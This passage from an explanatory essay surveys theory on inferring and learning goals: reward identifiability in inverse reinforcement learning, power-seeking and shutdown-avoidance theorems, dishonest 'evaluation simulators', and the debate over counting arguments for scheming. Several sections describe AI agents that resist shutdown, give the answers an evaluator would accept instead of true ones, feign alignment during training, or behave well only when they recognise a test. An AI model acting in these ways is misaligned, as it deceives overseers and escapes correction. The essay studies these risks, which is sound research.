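| Walk to the better tree | 0 | 0 + 9 − 5 = 4 |
| Pick at the better tree | 2 | 2 + 0 − 10 = −8 |

Under the shaped rewards, picking at once has a return of −4 and walking has a return of 4 − 0.9 × 8 = −3.2. Both returns have fallen by 5, the potential of the starting state, so walking is still better by 0.8. The shaped function looks like a different goal because it rewards walking and penalises picking good apples, but it leads to the same behaviour as the original.

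### How much ambiguity each model of behaviour leaves

Ng and Russell studied optimal agents whose rewards depend only on the current state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends the analysis to rewards that depend on the whole transition and to three standard models of behaviour. A model of behaviour is an assumption about how an agent's policy follows from its reward function.

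The simplest model assumes that the agent acts optimally. The Boltzmann-rational model allows for mistakes by making the probability of each action proportional to exp(β·Q), where Q is the best expected return available after that action and β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. With β = 1, the robot at the poor tree would walk 69% of the time. The third model, maximum causal entropy, assumes that the agent maximizes its return plus a bonus, weighted by α, for keeping its choices random.

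Noisy behaviour is more informative about the reward than optimal behaviour. An optimal robot walks every time, whether walking is better by 0.8 or by 80. If the robot is instead Boltzmann-rational, an observer who knows β can calculate the difference from how often it walks. The observer can also rule out the zero reward, because under that reward the robot would choose each option half the time.

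Skalse and Abate prove that both noisy models determine the reward function up to potential shaping and one other change, called S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps the action's expected reward the same. Suppose the robot can shake a branch, which drops an apple into the basket half the time and onto the ground otherwise. One reward function gives 1 for the basket and 0 for the ground, and another does the reverse. Shaking has an expected reward of 0.5 under both, so we cannot tell from the robot's behaviour which outcome its reward function favours.

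The optimal model leaves a larger set of possible reward functions, namely all those with the same optimal actions in each state. Even this result assumes that the agent takes each optimal action at least some of the time. If the agent may always break ties the same way, its behaviour no longer rules out the zero reward and many others.

| Assumed behaviour | Reward functions that remain possible | Errors in the assumption that never change the inferred ranking of policies |
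|---|---|---|
| Optimal, taking every optimal action | All with the same optimal actions | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Those that differ by potential shaping and S′-redistribution | A wrong value of β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Those that differ by potential shaping and S′-redistribution | A wrong value of α |

This ambiguity doesn't matter as long as the environment stays the same. Under either noisy model, all the remaining reward functions produce the same ranking of policies. Under the optimal model, they all have the same best policies but may rank suboptimal ones differently.

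The guarantee no longer holds when the environment changes. Suppose the robot can also pick an apple by hand, which always earns a reward of 0.6, so it prefers this to shaking under both reward functions. Its owners then fit a wider basket that catches 90% of the falling apples. Shaking is now worth 0.9 if the reward is for apples in the basket and 0.1 if it is for apples on the ground. The two reward functions therefore lead to different behaviour with the new basket, even though they led to the same behaviour with the old one.

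Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, even if it affects only one state. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two functions rank all policies alike. A small distance guarantees that optimizing one function loses little reward under the other. For any behaviour observed in the old environment, some pairs of compatible reward functions have a distance arbitrarily close to 1 in the new one. A tiny change is enough because some compatible functions contain enormous rewards and penalties that cancelled out exactly under the old probabilities. The theorem doesn't establish how common such functions are.

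### When the model of behaviour is slightly wrong

The results so far assume that the observer has the right model of behaviour. Skalse and Abate also work out which errors in the model are harmless. As the table shows, a wrong β or α is harmless in the noisy models, because it only rescales the inferred rewards. An observer who needs only the right optimal policies can use the Boltzmann-rational model even if the agent follows a different rule, as long as that rule gives every action some chance and makes the optimal actions the most likely.

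Neither noisy model tolerates an error in the discount factor. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with a discount factor of 0.9 chooses between the two trees, with the original rewards of 1 and 2. An observer who knows that β is 1 but thinks the discount factor is 0.89 could infer a reward of 1 for picking at the poor tree, 90.8 for walking and −100 for picking at the better tree. At 0.89, walking would have a return of 90.8 − 89 = 1.8, which fits the person's behaviour exactly. But at the true value of 0.9, its return is only 0.8, so a helper using these rewards with the correct discount factor would advise picking at the poor tree.

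The observer could avoid this mistake by ruling out such strange rewards, but that would be a further assumption about the person's goals. Errors about discounting are also likely in practice. Skalse and Abate note that most methods assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay reduces a reward by the same factor. Much behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically instead, with the first delays reducing a reward's value by a larger proportion than later ones.

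### Simplicity does not separate goals from irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a preference for simplicity is not enough to learn the model of behaviour and the reward function together. They describe an agent by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner represents the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

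For every policy and every reward function, some planner makes them compatible, because a planner can return that policy whatever reward function it receives. Without an assumption about the planner, behaviour therefore rules out no reward function.

A robot that always picks red apples could be good at pursuing a reward for red apples. It could also be minimizing its reward, with a penalty for red apples. Or it could have zero reward and a planner that always picks red apples.

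Simplicity does not favour the natural explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, as Wilson does. Suppose the simplest compatible pair takes K bits. We can run its planner on its reward function to get π, then define a new reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else. A greedy planner, which maximizes immediate reward, will then reproduce π. If these extra instructions take c bits, the artificial pair takes at most K + c, so no other explanation can be more than c bits simpler. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner minimize instead of maximize also gives a compatible pair of about the same length.

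The argument holds only if such operations are short in the chosen programming language. One could invent a language that encodes the intended pair as a single symbol, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

They also conjecture that the pair people would find reasonable is much more complex than the simplest pairs. A realistic planner would have to specify the size of every human bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of participants' social security numbers affected how much participants would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational. These observations support the conjecture but do not prove it.

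More data does not necessarily help. Observing an optimal agent in every possible environment would determine its reward function up to harmless rescaling. But if the agent may be irrational, the ambiguity remains even when the observer knows the whole policy, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. This does not prevent anyone from predicting the agent, because all the compatible pairs of reward function and planning method give the same policy, but a machine that is supposed to help a person could maximize the reversed reward and give them the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that such a machine needs "normative assumptions" about which goals and kinds of irrationality are plausible. They point out that people must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want.

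### The set of training-compatible goals

Developers who train an agent know which reward function they used, but not which goal the agent learned. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the training-compatible goal set as the reward functions under which the trained agent's action is optimal in every state it visited during training. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the set contains both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level".

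Earlier theorems by Turner and others showed that most possible reward functions favour actions that keep an agent's options open, such as avoiding shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar ask whether this is still true of the goals that remain after training. They consider an agent in a new state, where one action leads to permanent shutdown and the others lead to states it never visited in training. They assume that all rewards are at least zero.

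Suppose the agent can enter any of three rooms and stay there forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in a room is worth ten times its reward per step, whereas the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once. If a goal assigns 50 to shutdown and 1, 2 and 3 to the rooms, shutdown is optimal, because 50 is more than the 30 from staying in the best room. Swapping the 50 with any one room's reward makes entering that room optimal. There are therefore three goals under which avoiding shutdown is optimal and one under which shutdown is. All four are training-compatible, because none of these states occurred in training and so the swaps don't change any rewards there.

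The general proof uses the same swaps. Suppose the agent can return to each of n states often enough to collect more than one full reward there, after discounting. Then for every goal that leads it to choose shutdown, at least n goals lead it to avoid shutdown. The share of goals that lead it to avoid shutdown is therefore at least n/(n + 1), or 90% when n is nine.

To turn this share into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the training-compatible set. The argument requires a goal and its swapped versions to be equally likely. If training were 30 times as likely to produce the goal that favours shutdown as each of its three swapped versions, the agent would accept shutdown 10 times out of 11, even though three quarters of the goals would still avoid it. A counting argument infers that training will probably produce a solution with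 some property because most of the solutions that fit have it, and its reliability depends on the assumption about how likely training is to produce each solution.

Krakovna and Kramar call their assumptions simplifications and hope that others will relax them. They assume that the agent learns a goal, the environment has finitely many states and actions, the discount factor is high, and the agent cannot return from the new state to any training state. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a later paper on shutdown, points out that the result is analytic, not experimental. It replaces the assumption that an agent is optimal for a given reward with the assumption that it has learned some training-compatible goal.

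### Bounds on behaviour when the goal is known

An agent's behaviour in a new situation can be hard to predict even if its goal is known. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study an agent that chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to its internal model of the world. They assume the agent is grounded, meaning its model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment. The observer sees those decisions and their effects but not the model.

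In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 to make patients healthy. Blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1, also affects the outcome. In training, 40% of patients have a blood pressure of 1. Treatment 1 cures all of these patients, and treatment 0 cures half of them. After training, the AI must treat people who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1.

The training data show that, among the 40% who already had that blood pressure, treatment 1 cures more people than treatment 0, a difference of 20 per hundred of the whole population. The data do not show how the other 60% would respond once the drug had changed their blood pressure. Treatment 1 might cure all of them and treatment 0 none, or the reverse. The overall advantage of treatment 1 in the AI's model could therefore be anywhere from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Bellot and colleagues construct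 two models that both fit the training data exactly. One predicts cure rates of 80% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 0, and the other predicts 40% and 80%. An observer would need to know which model the AI has to predict which treatment it will choose.

Unlike the theorems on transfer in inverse reinforcement learning, this result can also show that an AI is predictable. If 80% of the training patients had had a blood pressure of 1, with the same cure rates among them, the advantage of treatment 1 would be between 0.2 and 0.6, so every compatible model would favour treatment 1. In this example, the AI becomes predictable once more than two thirds of the training patients have a blood pressure of 1.

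Bellot and colleagues' main theorem gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision by the agent when a change sets certain variables to known values. They call the agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if only one remains. Observing an agent grounded in several environments narrows the range of possibilities. If the agent knows only that some variables will behave differently, but not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision, whatever the training data.

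These bounds require the observer to know what the agent maximizes. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has learned its own measure of health in place of the intended one. If nothing connects the two measures, the advantage of treatment 1 could be anything from −1 to 1. If the AI's measure counts at least 90% of truly healthy patients as healthy, whatever their treatment and blood pressure, the range is −0.64 to 0.82. This is wider than the range for a known goal, but partial knowledge of how a learned goal relates to the intended one still rules out some extreme values.

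### Training environments that do not separate two goals

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) ask whether developers can train an AI agent to report honestly what its internal model represents as true, including facts the developers cannot check. They define an answer as honest if it is the most probable one according to the agent's model, and as truthful if it is correct. Under conditions they specify, honest and truthful answers coincide for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information.

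They describe the agent by the policy it would follow under each possible distribution of situations. The agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions, with respect to some goal, if its policy is optimal for that goal on every one of them. Their main definitions compare the training objective U with another goal, Ũ:

- A training environment has goal-environment ambiguity between U and Ũ if the two have exactly the same optimal policies on every training distribution.
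- Ũ substantially diverges from U if, on some distribution, every policy that is optimal for Ũ is very bad for U.
- An agent goal misgeneralizes if it is robustly capable for U on the training distributions, but on new ones it is robustly capable for some other goal and does very badly on U.

Lemma 1 concerns a training strategy that "may output any robustly capable agent" on the training distributions. If the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, the strategy may output an agent whose goal misgeneralizes.

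The proof takes an agent that is optimal for Ũ on every possible distribution. Because of the ambiguity, it is also optimal for U throughout training, so it is one of the robustly capable agents that the strategy may output. On the distribution where the goals diverge, it does very badly on U. More training data would not exclude this agent, because it is already optimal for U on every training distribution.

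### A grader who misses subtle bugs

To illustrate the problem, Friedl and colleagues describe an agent that learns to label code as correct or incorrect. A human engineer evaluates its answers. During training, the engineer can find every bug, so the evaluations are always right. Later, the agent receives code with subtle bugs that it can find but the engineer can't.

Let U give 1 point for the true label and Ũ give 1 point for the label the engineer would choose. In training these labels are always the same, so every policy scores equally on both goals. The environment is therefore ambiguous between them. Now consider a later batch in which every piece of code contains a subtle bug:

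| Agent | Average score in training, U and Ũ | Label for subtle bugs | Later score on U | Later score on Ũ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agent | 1 and 1 | Incorrect | 1 | 0 |
| Evaluation simulator | 1 and 1 | Correct | 0 | 1 |

The evaluation simulator gives whatever answer the evaluator would accept. Its later score of 0 on U shows that the goals substantially diverge. It still predicts the engineer's labels perfectly, so it hasn't lost any ability, and its failure counts as goal misgeneralization rather than incompetence. By Lemma 1, a strategy that may output any robustly capable agent may output this one.

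The developers could only reward agreement with the engineer, so the simulator pursues exactly that, even though they wanted it to label the code truthfully.

### What the two theorems on honesty establish

Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who already make mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best prediction of the evaluator's verdict, given what it can observe, differs from its best guess at the truth. For example, if the engineer always approved code with a certain rounding error, a capable agent could learn to expect this, and only the answer "correct" would earn full reward for such code. Friedl and colleagues prove that when mistakes are learnable, every robustly capable agent is a dishonest evaluation simulator.

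Random mistakes need not have this effect. If the engineer mislabelled a random 5% of the code, the true label would still be the best prediction of the verdict. The theorem also requires that the agent's answer affects only its score, and that different conditions have different optimal policies.

Theorem 5.2 covers evaluators who are always right in training but make mistakes on some other distribution, as in the code example. It states that a training strategy "indifferent between robustly capable agents" may output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. Both honest and dishonest agents earn full reward in this case, whereas under Theorem 5.1 every agent that maximizes its reward is dishonest. Theorem 5.2 does not give the probability of getting either kind of agent.

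The result therefore depends on what "indifferent" and "may output" mean. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if it may output either one "for all the developers know". This definition concerns what the developers know, not how likely each agent is. As long as its developers can't rule out either agent, an algorithm counts as indifferent whether it always produces the honest agent, always produces the simulator, or produces the simulator in one run out of a million.

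The abstract is broader than the theorem because it omits the indifference condition. It rules out any feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour and is certain to produce an honest agent. The theorem would not apply if developers could show that, because of its inductive bias, their training method always produces the honest agent rather than the simulator. The strategy would then no longer be indifferent between the two, even though both earn full reward.

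The theorem also assumes that the feedback depends only on what the agent does. Friedl and colleagues suggest trying to provide feedback with interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings. The honest agent and the simulator give identical answers in training, but they might compute them differently.

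## Do the theorems about goals share the weakness of the classical bounds?

Friedl and colleagues' result on honesty does not establish how often training produces an evaluation simulator. Classical theory likewise did not establish which function training would return, but people often misread it as predicting that learners with very large function classes would fail. People could misread the theorems about goals in the same way, as predictions of what training will produce.

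### Two theories with the same structure

The two bodies of theory match almost premise by premise.

| | Generalization | Learned goals |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Functions in a class | Reward functions, or agents that pursue them |
| What counts as fitting | Low training error | Optimal behaviour in every training situation |
| Typical negative result | If capacity is too high for the sample, a function can fit the data and still predict badly | If training does not separate two goals, an agent can earn full reward and later pursue the wrong one |
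| What the result leaves out | Which fitting function training selects | Which fitting goal training selects |

The no-free-lunch proof and Krakovna and Kramar's reward swaps also both place no constraints on what lies outside the training data. Real networks, however, tend to treat similar inputs alike. If a network has learned to value ripe apples in one orchard, it will probably value them in the next, so training is much less likely to produce a goal that swaps their value with that of some unrelated state.

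The proofs differ in what they hold fixed. The no-free-lunch theorem takes a given learner and finds a distribution on which it fails, while Friedl and colleagues' Lemma 1 takes a given training environment and finds an agent that would fail later. Neither proof accounts for how well a particular training method suits a particular kind of data, which most current explanations of generalization depend on.

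### Denying a guarantee and making a forecast

Theorems about goals can rule out a guarantee. If two goals fit the training record equally well, full reward in training does not prove that the agent has the intended one. This would be true even if every agent so far had learned the intended goal, just as the fundamental theorem of statistical learning is still true despite the success of deep learning.

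A forecast says that training will probably produce the wrong goal, and it needs more than the theorem provides. Let w(g) be a weight that says how likely training is to produce the goal g. Then

probability of a wrong goal = (sum of w(g) over the wrong training-compatible goals) / (sum of w(g) over all training-compatible goals).

The theorems help determine which goals belong in each sum, but not how much weight each goal gets. When the weights are unequal, a minority of the goals can have more total weight than the majority, as in the example with shutdown and three rooms.

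Krakovna and Kramar make such a forecast openly. They point out that earlier theorems about most reward functions do not show that a trained agent will seek power, because training shapes an agent's goals rather than drawing them at random from all possible rewards. They then assume a random draw from the smaller set of goals that fit the training record. One of the earlier results they build on, from Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), covers many kinds of decision-making, from optimal to random, and requires only that changing the goal can redirect the choice in enough ways. But to apply a claim about most goals to one trained agent, we still need to weight the goals by how likely training is to produce them.

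A forecast can also fail because the tendency it predicts does not narrow down the agent's choice enough. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves that any notion of power that could serve as a goal for agents in general leaves some pairs of options unranked. In many situations, therefore, knowing that an agent tends to seek power does not help predict its choice. It helps more when the agent has a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

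### A counting argument for overfitting

Researchers have debated the step from theorem to forecast mainly for scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives a counting argument for expecting it. An AI that is not scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal would give it a reason to behave well in training. More goals therefore lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers the looser argument that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone shows why training would avoid it.

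In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope answer with a parallel argument. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. So more networks overfit than generalize, and we should expect training to produce one that overfits. They argue that since this conclusion is false, the same reasoning cannot support a conclusion about scheming.

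Their example is a network that Caballero and others trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers (counting those with leading zeros) and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of possible functions from pairs to sums is 19,999 to the power of 100 million, or about 10^430,100,828. About 10^430,096,561 of these functions give the right answers on the 992 training problems. One picked at random from this smaller set would solve about one new problem in 20,000. Roughly one in 10 to the power of 185 million would solve more than half of the new problems, yet the trained network generalized.

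Most of these functions are too complicated for an ordinary network to represent. The small Inception network, for instance, has at most about 10 to the power of 15.9 million weight settings, so it could represent only a tiny fraction of them. This limit does not explain why networks avoid overfitting, because networks can still represent functions that fit the training data and generalize badly, as Huang and colleagues showed with their poisoned networks.

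Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability when there is no known reason to favour one. The principle works for the six faces of a die, because people make dice to be fair, but it fails for the angle at which a die comes to rest, since dice almost never balance on a corner.

"Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" concludes that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. The parallel with overfitting cannot support such a low figure, because refuting an argument for scheming is not evidence against scheming. The paper briefly offers other reasons. For example, networks favour functions whose outputs change slowly as the inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly in response to subtle cues. The paper also cites Miller and colleagues' finding that accuracy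 carries over to different test sets, but that finding had exceptions and concerned average accuracy rather than goals.

### Counting functions, programs or weights

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the essay was wrong to count functions. He agreed that doing so leads to false predictions, but said a sound counting argument is about algorithms, and many different algorithms can compute the same function.

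In the addition problem, suppose a learner draws files of 100,000 random bits, runs each as a program and ignores everything after the program ends. A program that adds digit by digit might take 1,000 bits, which leaves 99,000 bits free to take any value. A program that looks up the training answers needs about 14,000 bits for the 992 answers alone, so at most 86,000 bits are free. Files that add therefore outnumber files that look up the answers by about 2^13,000 to one, so by this count the learner should generalize. Hubinger argues that any formal account of neural networks must at least predict generalization, so the failure of a count that doesn't is weak evidence against the counts that meet this requirement.

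A commenter on the essay argued that a count of programs can still favour bad goals. A program that leaves its goal unspecified is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness, and the random bits that follow would supply its goal. If the program is also capable enough to realize that good answers in training serve almost any goal, it will perform well whatever those bits are. Another commenter objected that if simplicity determines the weighting, it should favour the simplest goals, and the number of goals no longer matters.

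Belrose answered that random programs are irrelevant to deep learning, where training adjusts the parameters of a network of fixed size and structure. Claiming that there are "lots of ways" to get a schemer means claiming that schemers have a high measure, or a large total weight under some stated rule. People can then debate whether the rule is good and test the claim empirically. Hubinger acknowledges that he has no airtight mathematical argument for scheming, and thinks researchers do not yet understand neural network parameters well enough to count over them effectively.

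Alex Turner, who had proved some of the power-seeking theorems, reached a similar conclusion in a memo inspired by a draft of the essay. Turner argued that a repaired argument would have to estimate how much of the space of weight settings leads to scheming, accounting for the many settings that compute the same function. Anyone who could do this could probably also make fundamental contributions to the theory of generalization. The memo's criticism does not apply to systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous agents, but the goal theorems are mainly about agents trained by reward.

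For ordinary generalization, researchers have begun to measure volume in weight space instead of counting functions, and the results are much more favourable. *Do highly over-parameterized neural networks generalize since bad solutions are rare?* (2022) proves that the average volume of weight settings that fit the data but generalize badly shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. The volume of all perfect fits also shrinks exponentially, so the paper needs a further condition to show that bad fits become rare among them. Roughly, the share of bad fits must not tend to be higher for the training sets that are hardest to fit.

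Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume around individual networks. They estimate that random initial weights would behave almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small trained language model, about once in 10 to the power of 360 million draws. Such estimates are useful mainly for comparing networks, and they found that overfitted networks took up less volume than networks that generalized. The estimates depend heavily on the method used, and a simple version gives volumes that are too small by millions of orders of magnitude.

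Volume is also an imperfect guide to what training finds. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, compared gradient-based learning with random sampling in binary networks. Gradient-based learning generalized better, but its advantage usually shrank as the training set grew, so volume may predict the result of training fairly well when there is enough data. However, none of these measurements sort networks by what they would pursue in new situations. To forecast what the fruit-picking robot will do in the second orchard, we would need to take the weight settings that fit the first orchard and compare the volume of those that pick ripe apples in the second with the volume of those that pick red ones.

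### Was it reasonable to expect overfitting?

Carlsmith replied to the essay that people had good reason to take overfitting seriously before they had evidence about it. Suppose all we know is that Bob ate at a restaurant in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. It seems reasonable to think he probably ate Chinese food. We then learn that on another day he went out in a town with 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and chose golf. Carlsmith doubts that this should change our view about the restaurant much.

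A rough calculation suggests that learning about the golf should change our view somewhat. Suppose we start out giving equal weight to two ideas: that Bob picks at random from all the venues, or that he first picks a type of venue, with each type equally likely. The probability of a Chinese restaurant is then 62%. Golf is much less likely under the first idea than under the second (9% against 33%), so learning about it lowers the probability of a Chinese restaurant to 46%. The number of Chinese restaurants is now weaker evidence that Bob will go to one, but it remains a serious possibility.

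If training picked evenly among all functions that fit the 992 additions, a network would be extremely unlikely to solve most new problems, so a single network that does solve them refutes the idea. But this result is only about functions, and it doesn't tell us how training distributes probability over goals.

Carlsmith agrees that evidence about overfitting could count against scheming, but only if someone identifies a property that training favours and schemers lack. The obvious candidate is simplicity, which might favour schemers because their goals can be very simple, or count against them because scheming requires extra reasoning. Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning matters more.

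*Scheming AIs* also considers how training might reach a goal step by step, an argument that does not depend on counting the goals that fit the training data. Suppose developers want an agent to collect gold coins, and every gold object in training is a coin. Early on, the agent learns to pursue gold things but sometimes follows its curiosity instead, which loses it some reward. Removing the curiosity may be the smallest change that earns full reward, in which case the agent would end up pursuing gold things in general. The result depends on where the agent started and which changes are easy to make.

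### Random chords and random goals

An online post from May 2026 uses Bertrand's paradox to explain why it is hard to choose a measure over goals. Draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and pick a chord of the circle at random. The paradox is that the probability of the chord being longer than a side of the triangle depends on what "at random" means:

- If we pick the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle, the probability is 1/3. With one endpoint at a corner of the triangle, the other has to fall on the third of the circle between the other two corners.
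- If we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it, the probability is 1/2, because the point has to be in the inner half of the radius.
- If we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the probability is 1/4, because the midpoint has to fall inside a circle half as wide.

Each method spreads probability evenly over a different quantity. The post argues that a "random goal" is just as undefined until someone describes the process that produces it.

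A commenter objected that we may not need to know the right measure, because almost any reasonable one would give goals compatible with human survival a tiny share. The author replied that this is a counting argument about counting arguments, so it faces the same difficulty. The author also argued that, of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny share would give it legs, but evolution produces legs easily under the right selection pressure. Another commenter complained that the post would rule out assigning probabilities to anything new. The author accepts that counting arguments are some evidence, but thinks they should carry less weight the less they resemble actual training.

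Plausible measures can differ by far more than the factor of two in Bertrand's example. In the addition problem, choosing a function uniformly at random makes good generalization practically impossible, while choosing a program uniformly at random can make it almost certain. Agreement among several measures about goals is therefore not enough to reassure us if none of them resembles what training does.

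### Can a trained agent's goal be separated from its behaviour?

Belrose and Pope consider one way to defend counting goals but not functions. If an AI had a separate internal slot for its goal, and the contents of that slot caused its behaviour, it might be right to spread probability over goals. They doubt that training produces such a slot, because it is usually more efficient for a network to specialize in its task than to remain able to pursue any possible goal. They see an AI's goal as a summary of its behaviour.

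They add that even an explicit internal objective may not describe what a system does. For example, a hospital planning system might use a language model to generate many possible operation plans, then pick the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With an enormous number of plans to choose from, the system would probably find plans that exploit errors in the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than clever ways to prevent lawsuits.

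This is a serious objection to theorems that assume the agent has learned a goal, as Krakovna and Kramar's does. The objection does not remove the ambiguity in the fruit-picking robot's case, because Shah and colleagues already define goal misgeneralization by behaviour. Belrose and Pope argue that training only has to produce systems that behave well in all the situations they are likely to encounter. But even if the robot is likely to be sent to the second orchard, training in the first cannot ensure that it behaves well there, whether or not it has a goal stored inside it.

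### The random-label test for theorems about goals

Zhang and colleagues' argument against bounds that ignore the labels suggests a similar test for goal theorems. If a theorem's premises hold equally in training runs that lead to the intended goal and in runs that do not, the theorem cannot explain the difference.

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem does badly on this test. Under the theorem, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals compatible with training favour avoiding shutdown, where n is the number of new states the agent can keep returning to. This bound does not depend on the rewards used in training. For example, developers might reward one agent throughout training for accepting shutdown and another for resisting it. If both then face a new choice about shutdown, with nine states they could keep returning to, the bound is 90% for each agent, because the theorem treats the new shutdown state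 as unrelated to anything in training. The bound would be the same if the training rewards had been random numbers. If the agents behave differently, the reason must be how training carries over to new states, which the theorem leaves out.

Friedl and colleagues' Lemma 1 does better, because its premise depends on the training environment. If the first orchard had included trees whose apples stay green when ripe, the goal of picking red apples would not have earned full reward, and the lemma would no longer apply to that pair of goals. The lemma can therefore help explain why robots trained in different orchards learn different goals, but not why one robot learns to pick ripe apples and another learns to pick red ones in the same orchard. McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT differed in this way after training on the same sentences.

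The ambiguity between goals is also not enough to usefully estimate how often training goes wrong. Suppose that in the same orchard, one training method almost always leads to picking ripe apples and another almost always leads to picking red ones. Bounds on the probability of the wrong goal that depend only on the orchard must hold for both methods, so they must run from nearly 0 to nearly 1. They would be vacuous for the same reason as the bounds that ignore labels.

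Theorems about every compatible agent avoid this problem because they do not require counting or weighting the agents. For example, Friedl and colleagues' theorem about learnable mistakes covers every robustly capable agent, so it applies whichever one training selects. Bellot and colleagues' bounds also avoid the problem when all the compatible models favour the same treatment. A forecast based on these theorems can still fail if the trained network is not optimal or does not fit the data as the theorem assumes.

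### Why goals may not turn out as well as labels did

Developers could see that networks had not overfitted by testing them on held-out data. A network that had only memorized its 992 additions would get almost every new one wrong, so a few test problems would reveal the failure. However, new data from the training distribution cannot reveal a goal that changes behaviour only in other situations. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an extreme case, in which a misaligned policy behaves well as long as it expects supervisors to penalize anything else. This behaviour earns high reward, which reinforces the misaligned goal, and the policy seeks power more directly once it detects that training has ended. This is a conjecture about highly capable systems, but if it is right, excellent results throughout training would be no evidence against it. Developers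 can also test agents in unfamiliar situations, but only in those they can construct, and an agent that recognizes a test may behave well during it.

A preference for simple functions is also less certain to help with goals, because the same bias that prevents memorization can favour the wrong goal. For addition, the intended rule was about 13,000 bits shorter than a table of the training answers, so even a crude preference for short programs would be enough to select it. Picking ripe apples and picking red apples are both simple goals, and redness may be easier to represent because it is directly visible. In the count of random programs, making a program one bit shorter doubles its share, so a goal that takes ten fewer bits to specify than the intended one would be about a thousand times as likely. A preference for small weights had a similar effect in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments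 with labels.

The classical theory was also too pessimistic about a success that had already been observed. Zhang and colleagues knew that their networks classified new images well, and wanted to know why. With goals, we don't yet know whether training succeeds. The classical theory's mistake is a reason to distrust forecasts that rely on counting, but it does not show that training produces the intended goals.

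Belrose and Pope argue that deep learning must be strongly biased towards generalizing as people want, since it would not be economically useful otherwise. A commenter replied that the bias probably has nothing to do with what people want. Developers have become fairly good at guessing how a network will generalize from given data, and when it generalizes wrongly, they collect different data and train it again. This works only for mistakes they discover. Researchers have also had decades to abandon methods that did badly on held-out data, but far less opportunity to abandon methods that produce the wrong goal, because their tests could not reveal it.

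## Which goals do trained networks learn when training leaves the choice open?

When two goals both earn full reward in training, researchers can find out which one an agent learned by testing it in a situation where the goals lead to different behaviour. If repeating the same training sometimes produces one goal and sometimes the other, chance determines the choice that the theorems leave open. If it nearly always produces the same goal, inductive bias determines it, and the result may be predictable. Experiments on video games, mazes and language models have found both patterns.

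### CoinRun and its repair

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach the coin in 100,000 computer-generated CoinRun levels, where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

The agent might have been heading for the wall beside the coin's usual place, so the researchers made that wall passable. The agent kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The training method also uses a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest at the wall, and adding or removing the coin did not clearly change it. The critic and the part of the agent that chooses actions had therefore learned different proxies for the coin from the same rewards.

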